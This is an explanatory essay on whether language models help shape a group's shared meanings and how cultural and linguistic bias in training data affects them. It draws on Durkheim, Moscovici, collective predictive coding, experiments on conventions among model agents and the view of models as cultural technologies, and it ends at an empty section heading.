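# Whether language models shape collective representations of reality, and how cultural bias in training data matters

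## Shared representations of the world, and how a language model learns from text

Collective representations are the concepts, categories, stories and values that members of a group share and use to understand the world. People pick up most of them through language, from parents, schools, news, books and conversation. Language models are computer programs that learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, called training data, which enables them to write and answer questions. They learn from the same language that carries collective representations, and they now produce a growing share of it. Some scholars hold that models take part in making shared meaning, others that models are tools people use to make it, and others that models spread the outlook of the cultures that dominate their training data.

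### What a group holds in common

Americans tend to remember D-Day, the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944, as the most important battle of the Second World War, while Russians remember Leningrad, according to *Memory's Malleability*, an article on the psychology of collective memory. *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?* gives Stalingrad as the Russian answer in this often-repeated example, but both sources make the point that the two groups remember the war differently. Groups can also agree on which event mattered but disagree about what it meant. *Who Were We?*, which deals with French memories of the past, notes that one version of colonization stresses its supposed civilizing benefits and another its dehumanizing side.

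The Allied landing in Normandy on 6 June 1944 is a fact, and it would remain one if everybody forgot it. If a man reads one book and concludes that a convoy battle in the Atlantic decided the whole war, he holds a personal belief. The American ranking of D-Day as the most important event of the war meets the two conditions that *Memory's Malleability* sets for a collective memory, because many people hold it and it helps them see themselves as one nation. Evidence constrains the ranking but cannot settle it, because people can judge importance by the number of dead, the effect on the outcome or the part their own side played. Some facts depend on shared acceptance but not on any one person's belief. A banknote has value only because people accept it, but someone who thinks it worthless can still buy bread with it.

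The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1858–1917) introduced the term "collective representations". He applied the idea to time and space as well as to stories about the past. Durkheim (1912) argued in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* that days, weeks and years follow the rhythm of a society's common activities, and that the calendar then keeps those activities regular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Émile Durkheim (1858—1917)* explains that he also thought words hold the experience a group has built up over centuries, far more than any individual could gather, and that people must adopt this stock of concepts even just to talk to one another. No speaker has all of these concepts, and in an 1898 essay, translated in *Sociology and Philosophy* (1953), Durkheim wrote that each individual contains a part, "but the whole is found in no one".

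Durkheim claimed too much in places. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Lukes objected that Durkheim confused the ability to classify things with the particular classes a society uses. A child must be able to recognize categories before anyone can teach her the local ones. The debate about language models depends only on the weaker claim that societies supply much of the content of people's categories, which survives the objection. Durkheim also did not think all shared ideas were equally true. He counted scientific ideas as collective representations too, but he distinguished these ideas, which researchers test against the world, from "mythological" truths, which hold within a group because the group accepts them.

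Things that people made can come to look like part of nature. *The Social Construction of Reality* (Berger and Luckmann, 1966) starts from the premise that people produce their social world together and that biology does not dictate its forms. Any action that people repeat frequently becomes "cast into a pattern" (quoted in UEN Pressbooks). Two neighbouring families might start eating together on Sundays because it suits them. Their grandchildren, who had no part in the decision, would see Sunday dinner as simply what one does. Institutions then confront the individual "as undeniable facts" (quoted by the Library of Social Science). Berger, writing alone, named three steps in this process. In externalization, people put their physical and mental activity into the world; in objectivation, the products of that activity take on a reality outside their makers; in internalization, people absorb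 that reality back into their own minds. Writing is one of these products, and a program that writes could enter the process at objectivation, whether or not it has a mind.

The psychologist Serge Moscovici, who adapted Durkheim's term to "social representations" in 1961, studied how new ideas enter common sense, using the spread of psychoanalysis in France as his case. He thought the purpose of social representations is to make "something unfamiliar, or unfamiliarity itself, familiar". *Social Representations* (2014) describes two processes that do this. Anchoring places the unfamiliar thing in a known category, as when someone thinks of psychoanalysis as a kind of confession. Objectification gives it a concrete form in images or statements, such as the image of a patient on a couch.

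Critics asked whether the theory required everyone to hold the same representations. Some of Moscovici's followers answered that people share a code for communicating but don't have to agree on what they say in it, and that their exchanges are full of contradiction. One person may also use incompatible ideas on different occasions, such as a scientific account of illness at the clinic and a religious one at a funeral.

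*Social Representations and Individual Representations* turns this looseness into something that researchers can measure. It defines the social representation of an object *O* in a population *P* as a mathematical set:

*SR(O, P)* = { the individual representation of *O* held by *i*, for every person *i* in *P* }

The social representation of contraception in Britain is then a set of more than 60 million individual representations, and no one person holds all of it. When the individual representations differ little, the social representation is what Moscovici called hegemonic. When they fall into groups that are similar within but differ from one another, it is polemical. Researchers question a sample of people and describe what their answers have in common, rather than listing the whole set.

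The definition suits empirical work, and most studies of language models and culture implicitly use something like it when they compare distributions of answers or words. But it misses properties that belong to a group as a whole, a problem the philosopher Rom Harré had already identified in Moscovici's school. An army's weight is the sum of its soldiers' weights, but its organization is a property of the whole army. A survey of individual opinions about the war would miss which version the state puts in its textbooks and who has the standing to change it. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* lists other places where a group keeps its past, including written narratives, folklore, monuments, rituals, holidays and songs.

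### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly from the web, where some languages and countries have far more pages than others. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty for each prediction is

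−log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it)

Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens.

Suppose the training data contain the words "the most important battle of the Second World War was" a hundred times, followed by "D-Day" 70 times and "Stalingrad" 30 times. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "D-Day" a probability of 0.7 and "Stalingrad" 0.3. The model then reproduces the ratio in the text without any programmer having made a judgement about the war. That ratio depends on who wrote, how much and in which language, so it may be a poor guide to how many people hold each view.

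When a model writes, a majority view in its training data can become the only view in its answers. If the model picks each answer at random according to its probabilities, about seven users in ten will read "D-Day". If it always picks the most probable continuation, all ten will. This example is simplified, because real models use all of the preceding text, and a passage about Soviet veterans would change the probabilities. Still, studies of cultural bias repeatedly find a gap between the spread of views in the data and the spread in the answers.

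After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, written by people or by other models, and train it to produce similar ones. They also have raters, who may be people or other models following written guidelines, compare two answers to the same question, and then train the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often use software to check the answers instead. Raters who like balanced replies could teach the model to say that historians disagree and to mention both battles, so its answers need not reflect the 70 to 30 ratio. Raters who shared one national view of the war could instead make its answers more one-sided. In both cases, the model acquires habits from far fewer people than wrote its training data.

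The last influence is the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model together with any instructions that the company running the service has placed before it. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, only the text on which it bases its next prediction. The same model may therefore name one battle when a user asks in English and another when a user asks in Russian or requests the view of a schoolteacher in Volgograd. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so part of an answer can come from pages that were never in the training data. A model therefore has no single opinion. Researchers measure how it answers certain prompts, and what they find with one way of asking may not hold for another.

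### Cultural bias and linguistic bias

Cultural bias is a systematic lean in a model's outputs towards the values, knowledge or viewpoint of some cultures over others. It is a pattern across many questions, so one odd answer does not amount to bias. Linguistic bias is a systematic difference in the quality or content of answers depending on the user's language or dialect. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model that makes more algebra mistakes when the question is in Swahili has a linguistic bias, even though algebra hardly depends on culture. A model that writes faultless Arabic but gives marriage advice based on American customs has a cultural bias, which a grammar test would not detect.

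Calling an answer biased requires a standard, and the standard depends on the question. If a model gives the date of a Kenyan election, a reference book can show whether it is right. But there is no correct ranking of obedience and independence as desirable qualities in a child, so researchers usually compare the model's ranking with survey responses from a particular country. When two populations disagree, a single fixed answer cannot match both.

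A model can get a cultural meaning wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it defaults to another culture's meaning, and these faults call for different tests. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) uses the thumbs-up to show how meaning depends on context. The gesture signals approval in Western cultures, but people in parts of the Middle East and Africa can take it as an offensive sign of contempt. If a user in one of those places asks a model to draft a friendly message to an older relative, and the draft ends with a thumbs-up symbol, the training data may have contained too little about local manners for the model to do better. Or the model might explain the insult correctly if asked directly, but have used the Western meaning because nothing in the request indicated a different one.

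Researchers can distinguish missing cultural knowledge from a Western default by asking a model the same question twice, first naming the culture and then leaving it out. A wrong answer when the culture is named indicates missing knowledge, and the obvious remedy is more and better text. A right answer when the culture is named, followed by a Western answer when it isn't, indicates a default. More text may do little about that, but changes in post-training might help, as might having the model ask users where they live. Tests of factual knowledge about a country cannot detect such a default, and questionnaires that name no country cannot distinguish it from missing knowledge. Even correct knowledge may come from outsiders' descriptions, so a model can describe a custom accurately but explain it in terms that the people who practise it would reject.

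### From training data to what a group shares

The worry that language models change collective representations depends on a causal chain with four links, each of which needs its own evidence: training data, model output, individual uptake, and change in what a group shares. Uptake means that people or institutions adopt, reuse or keep wording or ideas that a model produced.

If a count shows that American accounts of the war far outnumber Russian ones in the training data, the model's output is likely to lean American. But post-training may have removed that lean, and a prompt in Russian may bring up the Russian version, so researchers have to test the answers. They also cannot infer a lean in the data from a lean in the answers, since the raters could have introduced it.

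If a chatbot's answers about the Second World War lean towards one view, whether users adopt that view depends on who asks, what they ask and what they do with the reply. Few people put a survey question about the war to a chatbot. Those who ask for help with an essay may delete a sentence about D-Day, argue with it, or copy it without believing it. The number of users shows only how many people might see such answers. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed on 3 December 2026. That total may count some people more than once because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes, one person can have several accounts and devices.

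The hardest step to establish is how changes in individuals' views add up to a change in the group's. Suppose everyone in a population rates the importance of D-Day from 0 to 10, and each person, after talking to a model, moves a tenth of the way towards the rating it suggests. If the model suggests the same rating to everyone, the gaps between people shrink by a tenth and the variance of their ratings falls by 19 percent. This is an example of homogenization, a fall in the variety of expression or thought across a population. If the model instead suggests a more extreme version of each user's own view, the gaps grow. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes from a report of only how far people moved. The change may also fade within a week, or disappear after conversations with relatives who remember the war differently.

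Models can also influence people who never use them. If a ministry let a model draft a school history book, the book could alter what a generation learns. On Berger and Luckmann's account, those pupils would take the new version as simply the way things were. Studies of individual users would miss this effect, and studies of whole populations may find that a country's writing has changed without showing whether models, films, migration or a new curriculum changed it.

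People can also publish text that models have influenced, which developers then collect to train the next models. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Once this loop exists, a close match between a model's answers and a population's views could mean that the model learned from the people or influenced them. Researchers can use text written before chatbots came into wide use, in late 2022, as a baseline for telling which came first.

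## The view that models take part in making shared meaning

To show that language models take part in making shared meaning, researchers need evidence that a model learns some of what a group shares and that its output helps sustain or change what the group shares. They have mostly studied one question or the other.

### What a model could inherit from a group

A language model can tell a user which mushrooms are likely to be deadly, even though it has never seen or tasted one. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Generative Emergent Communication* with their "collective world model" hypothesis. They argue that people build internal models of the world through their senses and together encode them in language, and that a language model recovers part of these internal models' structure by learning to predict the resulting text.

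The hypothesis is based on a theory called collective predictive coding. Predictive coding is the idea that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. The collective version applies this idea to a group, whose members adjust their language together so that each can predict the world better.

Suppose that K people gather mushrooms, and let k stand for any one of them. Her observations, xₖ, are what she sees, smells and tastes, and her actions, aₖ, are what she picks and eats. From these she forms an internal representation, zₖ, in which, say, pale mushrooms with white gills go with stomach cramps. Nobody else can inspect it. What the gatherers do have in common is m, the words and sentences they exchange. Going from language down to experience, the theory assigns the probability

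*p*(m) × ∏ₖ *p*(zₖ | m, aₖ) *p*(xₖ | zₖ, aₖ)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ₖ multiplies the terms for all K people. The formula starts with how probable a set of shared words is, then asks how probable each person's representation is given those words, and how probable her observations are given her representation. A newcomer who learns the name "death cap" expects harm before she has tasted anything. Going from experience up to language, the theory uses

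*q*(m | z₁, …, z_K) × ∏ₖ *q*(zₖ | xₖ, aₖ)

where *q* stands for an estimate. Each gatherer estimates her own representation from what she has perceived and done, and the group settles on words that suit everybody's representations. The words are good if they keep a quantity called the collective free energy low:

F = D[*q*(m | z₁, …, z_K) ‖ *p*(m)] + Σₖ ( Eₖ + D[*q*(zₖ | xₖ, aₖ) ‖ *p*(zₖ | m, aₖ)] )

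D measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and Σₖ adds up the terms for all K people. The D before the sum is the penalty for fitting everyone's representations into one language. Eₖ is person k's prediction error, the same kind of penalty that pretraining applies to a model's guesses about the next token. The last D grows as person k's private representation departs from what the common words lead people to expect. A gatherer with unusual experiences therefore either predicts badly or thinks in ways that the common language doesn't support, unless the others change their words.

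No one can see every gatherer's representation and calculate the best names. Taniguchi and colleagues show how two people could still arrive at them by playing a naming game. Both look at the same mushroom, and the speaker names it. The listener compares how well that name and her own current name fit her representation. If the speaker's name fits at least as well, she adopts it; if it fits half as well, she adopts it with a probability of one half. She then updates what she has learned, and they swap roles. This rule is equivalent to the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical procedure, so over many rounds the pair come to use each name as often as an observer who could see both representations would choose it. Taniguchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the rule also predicted how often human players accepted a partner's name, but they call it an open question whether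 conversation across a real society works the same way.

The language model comes in at the end of a chain:

{zₖ} → m → z_LM

The braces contain the internal representations of all the people in the society, m is now the text they have written, and z_LM is the model's internal state when it processes that text. The model has access only to m, not to the people or the mushrooms, and Taniguchi and colleagues compare m to a fossil record. They argue that z_LM must nevertheless take on the relational structure of the human representations, so that things people treat as similar lie close together in the model. Older, simpler programs that turned words into lists of numbers already showed a similar effect. Subtracting the numbers for "UK" from those for "London" and adding those for "France" gave a result close to "Paris".

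"Must" is too strong, because different internal arrangements can predict the same sentences equally well, and anything gatherers know but never put into words, such as the exact smell of a bad mushroom, cannot pass through m. Taniguchi and colleagues concede that direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited. "Collective" also needs care, because the formula for F counts each person once, while training data give more weight to people who write more.

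Even if the hypothesis is entirely right, it covers only what models learn from people, since every arrow in the chain points towards the model. A perfect model that nobody read would not change the language. For a model to take part in making shared meaning, the next period's m would have to depend on z_LM as well as on z₁ to z_K, which requires a further premise about what people do with the model's output.

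### How a model's wording could become a group's wording

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, supply such a premise, which they call "recursive semantic normalization". The term describes how people repeatedly take up, judge, reuse and keep model-generated wording until it becomes part of the language later speakers draw on. This process continues even if no developer trains another model on the results, because later speakers still encounter the altered language.

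When a teacher asks for comments on a pupil's essay, models tend to propose certain wordings and not others. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this range the candidate space. The teacher selects from it by her professional standards. Uptake occurs when she puts one of the comments in her report, or remembers the phrase and later writes it without help. Its persistence can range from less than a week, if everyone forgets it, to years, if the school copies it into a marking guide. School jargon also changes without models, so measuring their contribution requires a counterfactual baseline, meaning the language that school reports would have contained if nobody had taken up a model's wording. If 40 percent of reports contain a phrase and 30 percent would have contained it regardless, models account for ten percentage points.

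Liapis and Panagopoulos draw five propositions from this scheme. One is that generation alone changes nothing, so a million unread comments would not change the language of schools. Another distinguishes transformation from reproduction. If teachers choose phrases they would have used anyway, the phrases stay equally common, but a machine now helps keep them in use. Researchers can detect this only from records of where the phrases came from, not from word counts.

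The remaining propositions concern power and scale. An examination board that writes a phrase into its guide has far more effect than a teacher who uses it once. Developers also have power, since a phrase that models never propose cannot enter shared language through them. Teachers who use the same few models are offered the same phrases, so their language can shift in one direction even if none of them copied another. Small effects can also add up. If schools replace a random 5 percent of their phrases each year with phrases from a stable stock that models supply, about 64 percent will have come from that stock after 20 years, provided no other phrases displace them.

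Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that a frequent phrase has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect one another to use it, and institutions write it into templates, guides or model answers. In the school, a pupil who words her answer differently may now lose marks. This can happen without anyone involved knowing that the phrase came from a model. Once the teacher uses the phrase as her own, parents trust it as they trust her, even if the same phrase has reached thousands of schools from one company. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this "provenance laundering". It does not make the phrase wrong, but parents lose the clue that would have led them to check it differently.

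They also say what would count against their account. Two results would damage it most. If the same changes appeared where few people used models, or before people used them, models would not be the cause. If wording disappeared after the occasion that produced it, later speakers would have nothing to inherit. Two other results would only narrow the claim: heavy use of models might change vocabulary but never the distinctions people draw, or phrases might become common without anyone treating them as correct. There is substantial evidence that people adopt the characteristic words of models, at least for academic, institutional and spoken English. Liapis and Panagopoulos report no evidence so far of changes in concepts, and no systematic evidence of the three markers. Their account is a well-specified hypothesis, but its most important parts remain untested.

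The idea applies to more than wording. In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues proposed the broader idea of machine culture, in which, as Liapis and Panagopoulos summarize it, machines generate, transmit and select cultural variants. For example, a model generates a variant when it suggests a story and transmits one when it explains a proverb to a child, while a program that ranks videos selects among variants. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a shift from AI that amplifies human culture to AI that produces culture, with examples including game strategies, visual art and scientific results.

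*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment on whether people keep and pass on strategies devised by machines. It used 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. In 15 populations, three members of the first generation were machines, and the other 15 were all human. The machines' strategies could outlast the machines if people rarely found them on their own but could easily learn them and pass them on. The all-human populations show what happens without machines, a comparison that is hard to make in real societies, so the experiment is good evidence that people can adopt and keep what a machine devised. But the participants were solving problems in which some strategies worked better than others. Ways of describing marriage or a war aren't scored like this, so people may keep or drop them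 for different reasons.

### Conventions that no person chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether groups of models could form a convention of their own, rather than only pass on what people had already written. They ran 24 copies of the same model, called agents, and paired them at random. Each agent picked one of ten letters as a "name". Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five encounters, and its prompt didn't mention a larger group.

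The agents still all came to use the same letter, and that letter differed from run to run. Three of the four models reached agreement within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 or 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

The groups also developed preferences that the agents had not shown at the start. Choosing between the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third encounter they picked it 56.3 percent of the time, and the preference grew from there. This happened because agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. When the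 researchers swapped the letters in that history, the agent chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias. That is accurate if "individual bias" means a preference in an agent's first choice. But the uneven reactions were already present in each copy of the model, and interaction brought them out. A test that asks one model one question would still have missed them.

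These conventions could be fragile. The researchers added agents that always used the rival letter and measured how many were needed to change the convention. For one model, 2 percent was enough to overturn the weaker convention, while another model's convention held until these agents made up 67 percent of the group. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized the game from their training data and repeated its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that an agent cannot predict which letter will win just from knowing the game. When they asked the models, all of them took it for a two-player game, in which the best strategy is to stay with whatever worked first. If agents had followed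 that strategy rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The reply is convincing about the choice of letter, but weaker on the habit of repeating a success, which the models may well have learned from text. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that repeating a success would be a natural inference from the prompt.

Whether such a convention counts as a norm depends on the definition. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose one that makes no assumptions about minds and can apply to people, animals or programs. By their definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a norm if it disappears when members can no longer reward or punish one another, and if similar groups can settle on different regularities. Driving on the left qualifies because drivers punish those who get it wrong and a country could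 just as well have chosen the right. The definition excludes regularities explained by the environment, such as animals all drinking at the only waterhole.

The letter game also meets Anagnou and Salge's definition of a norm, though they point out that the experimenters gave the agents a stake by telling them to collect points. The game therefore cannot show which norms models would form from their own motives. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a version without explicit rewards, in which 24 GPT-4o agents still moved towards a shared name. Agents evidently don't need points to agree, but under Anagnou and Salge's definition, agreement with nothing at stake is not a norm.

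Group size also affects which word a group settles on. Anagnou and Salge discuss a follow-up study in which, above a certain number of agents, every group that agreed settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the pair of words. Above it, interaction turns a slight preference from training into a certainty, so the outcome is no longer arbitrary. A very large population of identical agents would then act more as an amplifier of that preference than as a community working out its customs. None of these groups included people, so the experiments cannot show how a mixed population would behave.

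### The argument and its disputed premise

The case for the view can now be put as an argument with five premises.

1. A group's language carries part of the structure of what its members believe, distinguish and value.
2. A model trained on that language acquires some of this structure and uses it to generate wording that nobody had written before.
3. People and institutions take up some of this wording and keep it.
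4. As a result, the group's language differs from what it would otherwise have been, or depends on models for part of its upkeep.
5. Whatever regularly supplies wording that a group takes up and keeps takes part in making the group's shared meanings.

It follows from these premises that models take part in making shared meaning. Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, and the second requires only a modest form of the collective world model hypothesis. The third and fourth are empirical, and there is decent evidence for them in the case of vocabulary but little so far in the case of concepts. More data cannot settle the fifth, because it is a definition of "taking part".

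In *The Post-Turing Condition*, Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) reject the premise that models take part in making meaning, but accept much of the rest of this view. They agree that people build models' outputs into their shared practices, and that the outputs then affect how people interpret events and coordinate, but they write that models do this "without themselves participating in meaning formation". In their view, meaning arises when at least two subjects turn towards the same object and can disagree about it. Two gatherers who argue over a mushroom are making meaning, and one of them may fall ill if they get it wrong. A model can write arguments for either side, but it doesn't perceive the mushroom or have a position of its own. They worry more about future machines with sensors, which might settle interpretations among themselves and leave people out, though they would call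 even this only "meaning-like coordination".

Their objection assumes that participation requires understanding, which the sociologist Elena Esposito denies. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Esposito, 2025) uses the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's concept of communication, which does not require people to share thoughts. An article succeeds if its readers use it to form their own thoughts, which will differ from the writer's. On this view, an algorithm that understands nothing can be a partner in communication if people can make something informative out of its output. Translation programs, for example, find regularities in multilingual texts, and neither they nor their programmers need to know Chinese to translate from it. Esposito's book *Artificial Communication* therefore proposes its title as a better name than "artificial intelligence." Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*,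 had been more cautious, calling algorithms "social agents" but leaving open whether the concept of communication should be extended to them.

Ordinary cases favour Esposito on this point. A child who brings home a slang word without understanding it can still help it spread, and it would be odd to say that she played no part. Somebody in the exchange does seem to need to understand, and with a chatbot the user does. This is also the view's main weakness, because the model's contribution counts only once a person has made sense of it. Scholars who regard models as a cultural technology start from that dependence.

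Requiring an intention to change the language works no better, because linguists have long described language change as the unplanned result of many people trying to say something else, as Liapis and Panagopoulos note. It is harder to dismiss the narrower requirement that participants mean to say something, as the people whose talk changes a language do. Anagnou and Salge's definition avoids this issue because it requires only that agents act as if something is at stake. That is a sensible way to run experiments, but it cannot persuade someone who thinks that meaning something is essential.

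Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, go further and call models social actors. They draw on a sociological tradition that counts any entity as an actor if its behaviour influences the behaviour of others within a social system, and they say this implies neither consciousness nor moral agency. But a traffic light also meets this condition. Unlike a traffic light or a printing press, a model produces new wording to fit what a particular person is trying to say, often before she has settled on how to say it. This is the feature in the second premise, and the argument is stronger if it rests on that feature than on the word "actor".

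Accountability is the hardest requirement for models to meet. A pupil can appeal against a mark, and a teacher who can't defend it loses standing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that people can contest a doctor's or lawyer's advice and hold the adviser responsible, whereas a model has no professional duties and people have no recourse against it. They treat this as a danger of relying on models, not as a reason to deny them the status of actors. A user can correct a model in conversation, but the correction doesn't change its parameters, and the next user may get the same answer. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologize for breaking a norm and then carry on as before.

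Yet accountability can't be a condition for influencing shared meaning, because an anonymous rumour can change what a town believes even though nobody answers for it. Accountability does matter for the authority to say which uses are correct. Dictionary editors and examination boards have that authority partly because others can challenge them. Liapis and Panagopoulos don't grant models this authority, and the fifth premise doesn't require it, since it says that models contribute wording and leaves judgement to people.

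Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that models can influence shared meaning even if people do all the judging, because people's standards can shift as familiar wording comes to seem appropriate. A teacher who approves a model's comment this year may be applying a sense of good style that she formed by reading such comments last year. If this happens widely, models help shape the standards by which people judge their output, so human approval cannot serve as an independent check on their influence. Researchers could test the idea by asking teachers to rate the same comments before and after months of working with a model, and comparing their ratings with those of colleagues who had worked without one.

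## The view that models are tools and people make the meaning

If a model's wording means something only once a person has made sense of it, a model may be more like a printing press than a speaker. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They described large models as a new way for people to use what others have found out, and argued against thinking of the models mainly as intelligent agents.

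They call models both cultural and social technologies. One of the four, Cosma Shalizi, explains the first term in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025). People pass on every technology, from pottery to programming, but a cultural technology changes how they pass things on, as writing, printing and sound recording did. A social technology, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election, reorganizes information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. A chatbot that writes a cover letter does both. It draws on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the raters in post-training. The applicant sees only a machine, but it puts her into a relationship with all of these people.

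On this account, people make the meaning because only they have the abilities that give a culture its content. They act on a changing world, build and revise new models of it, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies spread the results, but as Farrell and colleagues put it, "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". The idea goes back to *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation*, in which Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik called language models "imitation engines" and compared them with children at discovering new tools and causal relationships. The children did better at finding causes. Those were early models, so the comparison explains where the thesis came from but is a poor guide to what models can do now.

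### What a price leaves out

Suppose the price of coffee rises by a fifth. The cause could be a frost in Brazil, a dock strike or a new taste for coffee in China. A café owner doesn't need to know which. She buys less or charges more, and thousands of others do the same, so together they adjust to an event most of them never heard about. The economist Friedrich Hayek valued prices for this reason. Farrell and colleagues use the price as their model of a lossy representation, meaning one that is incomplete, selective and "uninvertible". A summary is uninvertible if two different situations can produce the same summary. A frost and a strike can produce the same price, so nobody can work out the cause from the price alone. Prices also leave out some things, such as the harm from carbon emissions, unless a government taxes the emissions.

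A model's summary of text works in a similar way. Suppose a council asks residents about closing a library and has a model summarize the 500 letters it receives. The summary reports that most residents object, mainly because children do their homework there. A councillor can read it in a minute instead of spending a week on the letters. But many different sets of letters could have produced the same summary, and she cannot recover from it the letter from a man who said the library is the only polling station he can enter in a wheelchair. The political scientist Daniel Berliner raised this problem for public consultations in 2024. As Farrell and Shalizi (2026) report in *AI as Social Technology*, he found language programs good at grouping common views but weak at noticing rare and unexpected ones, which may be what officials most need to hear. A current model would probably find the wheelchair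 letter if the councillor asked for unusual points, but she would have to think to ask.

Few prompts exactly match anything in the training data, so a model has to treat each one as similar to others and build on what usually followed those. Shalizi calls this smoothing. It lets a model give a sensible answer to a question nobody has asked before, but it also determines, before the model receives a prompt, which differences the model will ignore. Those differences may hardly matter for a question about a church wedding in Ohio, but they may be what distinguishes a ceremony that only a few villages hold. Farrell and Shalizi add that any statistical model trained to do well on average gives up some accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones, and that it may not signal when a case is rare.

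The comparison with prices is weak in two ways. Nobody mistakes a price for a full account of how coffee is grown, but a summary is text, like the letters, and can pass for a complete report. Wrong prices also get corrected faster. If coffee is too cheap, people buy more and the price rises, but a poor description of a village ceremony can stay in a large model until its developer trains a new one.

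### Who gains from a category

Farrell and Shalizi shift the emphasis from the cultural to the social side of the thesis. In their 2026 essay, they focus on how a model's simplifications, which they call coarse-grainings, interact with those that offices, markets and armies already use, and they say less about what a model is. They also put more weight on power, since a simplification that helps everybody coordinate can still help some people more than others.

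Farrell and Shalizi's example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting each load. Suppose the top grade included all grain scoring 80 or more out of 100. A farmer who delivered grain worth 95 would get the same price as one who delivered 80. The elevator owner, who bought and stored the grain, could then mix the 95 with an equal amount of 70, which averages 82.5, and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to say how, because the scheme looked like a technical matter. People who lose out from a model's categories may find it even harder to explain how, because even the model's developers can't fully say which differences it ignores. For the same reason, Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that officials will find a bureaucracy that relies on models harder to steer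 than either its supporters hope or its critics fear.

The essay's example of the United States armed forces bears more directly on shared concepts. The services use different words for similar things, and sometimes the same word for different things, so often that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardize terms. Models could easily translate between the services' jargons. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the navy and the air force work. A smooth translation would hide these, and both services would wrongly believe they shared a concept until an operation went wrong. Farrell and Shalizi still expect the benefits to outweigh the harms on average.

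### Four versions of the idea

Scholars who call models cultural technologies disagree about whether people make the meaning. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, sorts them into four groups and places himself in the first, which he calls Gopnikism. Its members see culture mainly as useful knowledge that people have learned from the world by trial and error, and models as a way to pass it on.

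Interactionists, who build on the work of the anthropologist Dan Sperber, focus on the listener. As people retell stories, they drop awkward details and make the stories easier for human minds to grasp. The effect of models on a culture would then depend on how people interpret their output, including how readily people see a mind behind any fluent speech.

Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby, in his book *Language Machines*, hold that the most important properties of language don't depend on the world it describes or on what speakers intend. In their view, a model that has captured the system of language produces culture, whether or not anyone means anything by it. Structuralism is therefore much closer to the view that models help make shared meaning than to Gopnikism.

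The last group follows Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in treating a model as a performer of roles. Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a model can start without picking one, give answers that fit fewer and fewer objects, and settle on one only when the player asks it to reveal the object. Similarly, it can draw on many characters and situations from human writing, and the conversation determines which of them appear. On this view people supply the roles, but Shanahan doubts that the line between playing a role and being an agent will stay clear as such systems act more in the world.

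### How large the effects could be

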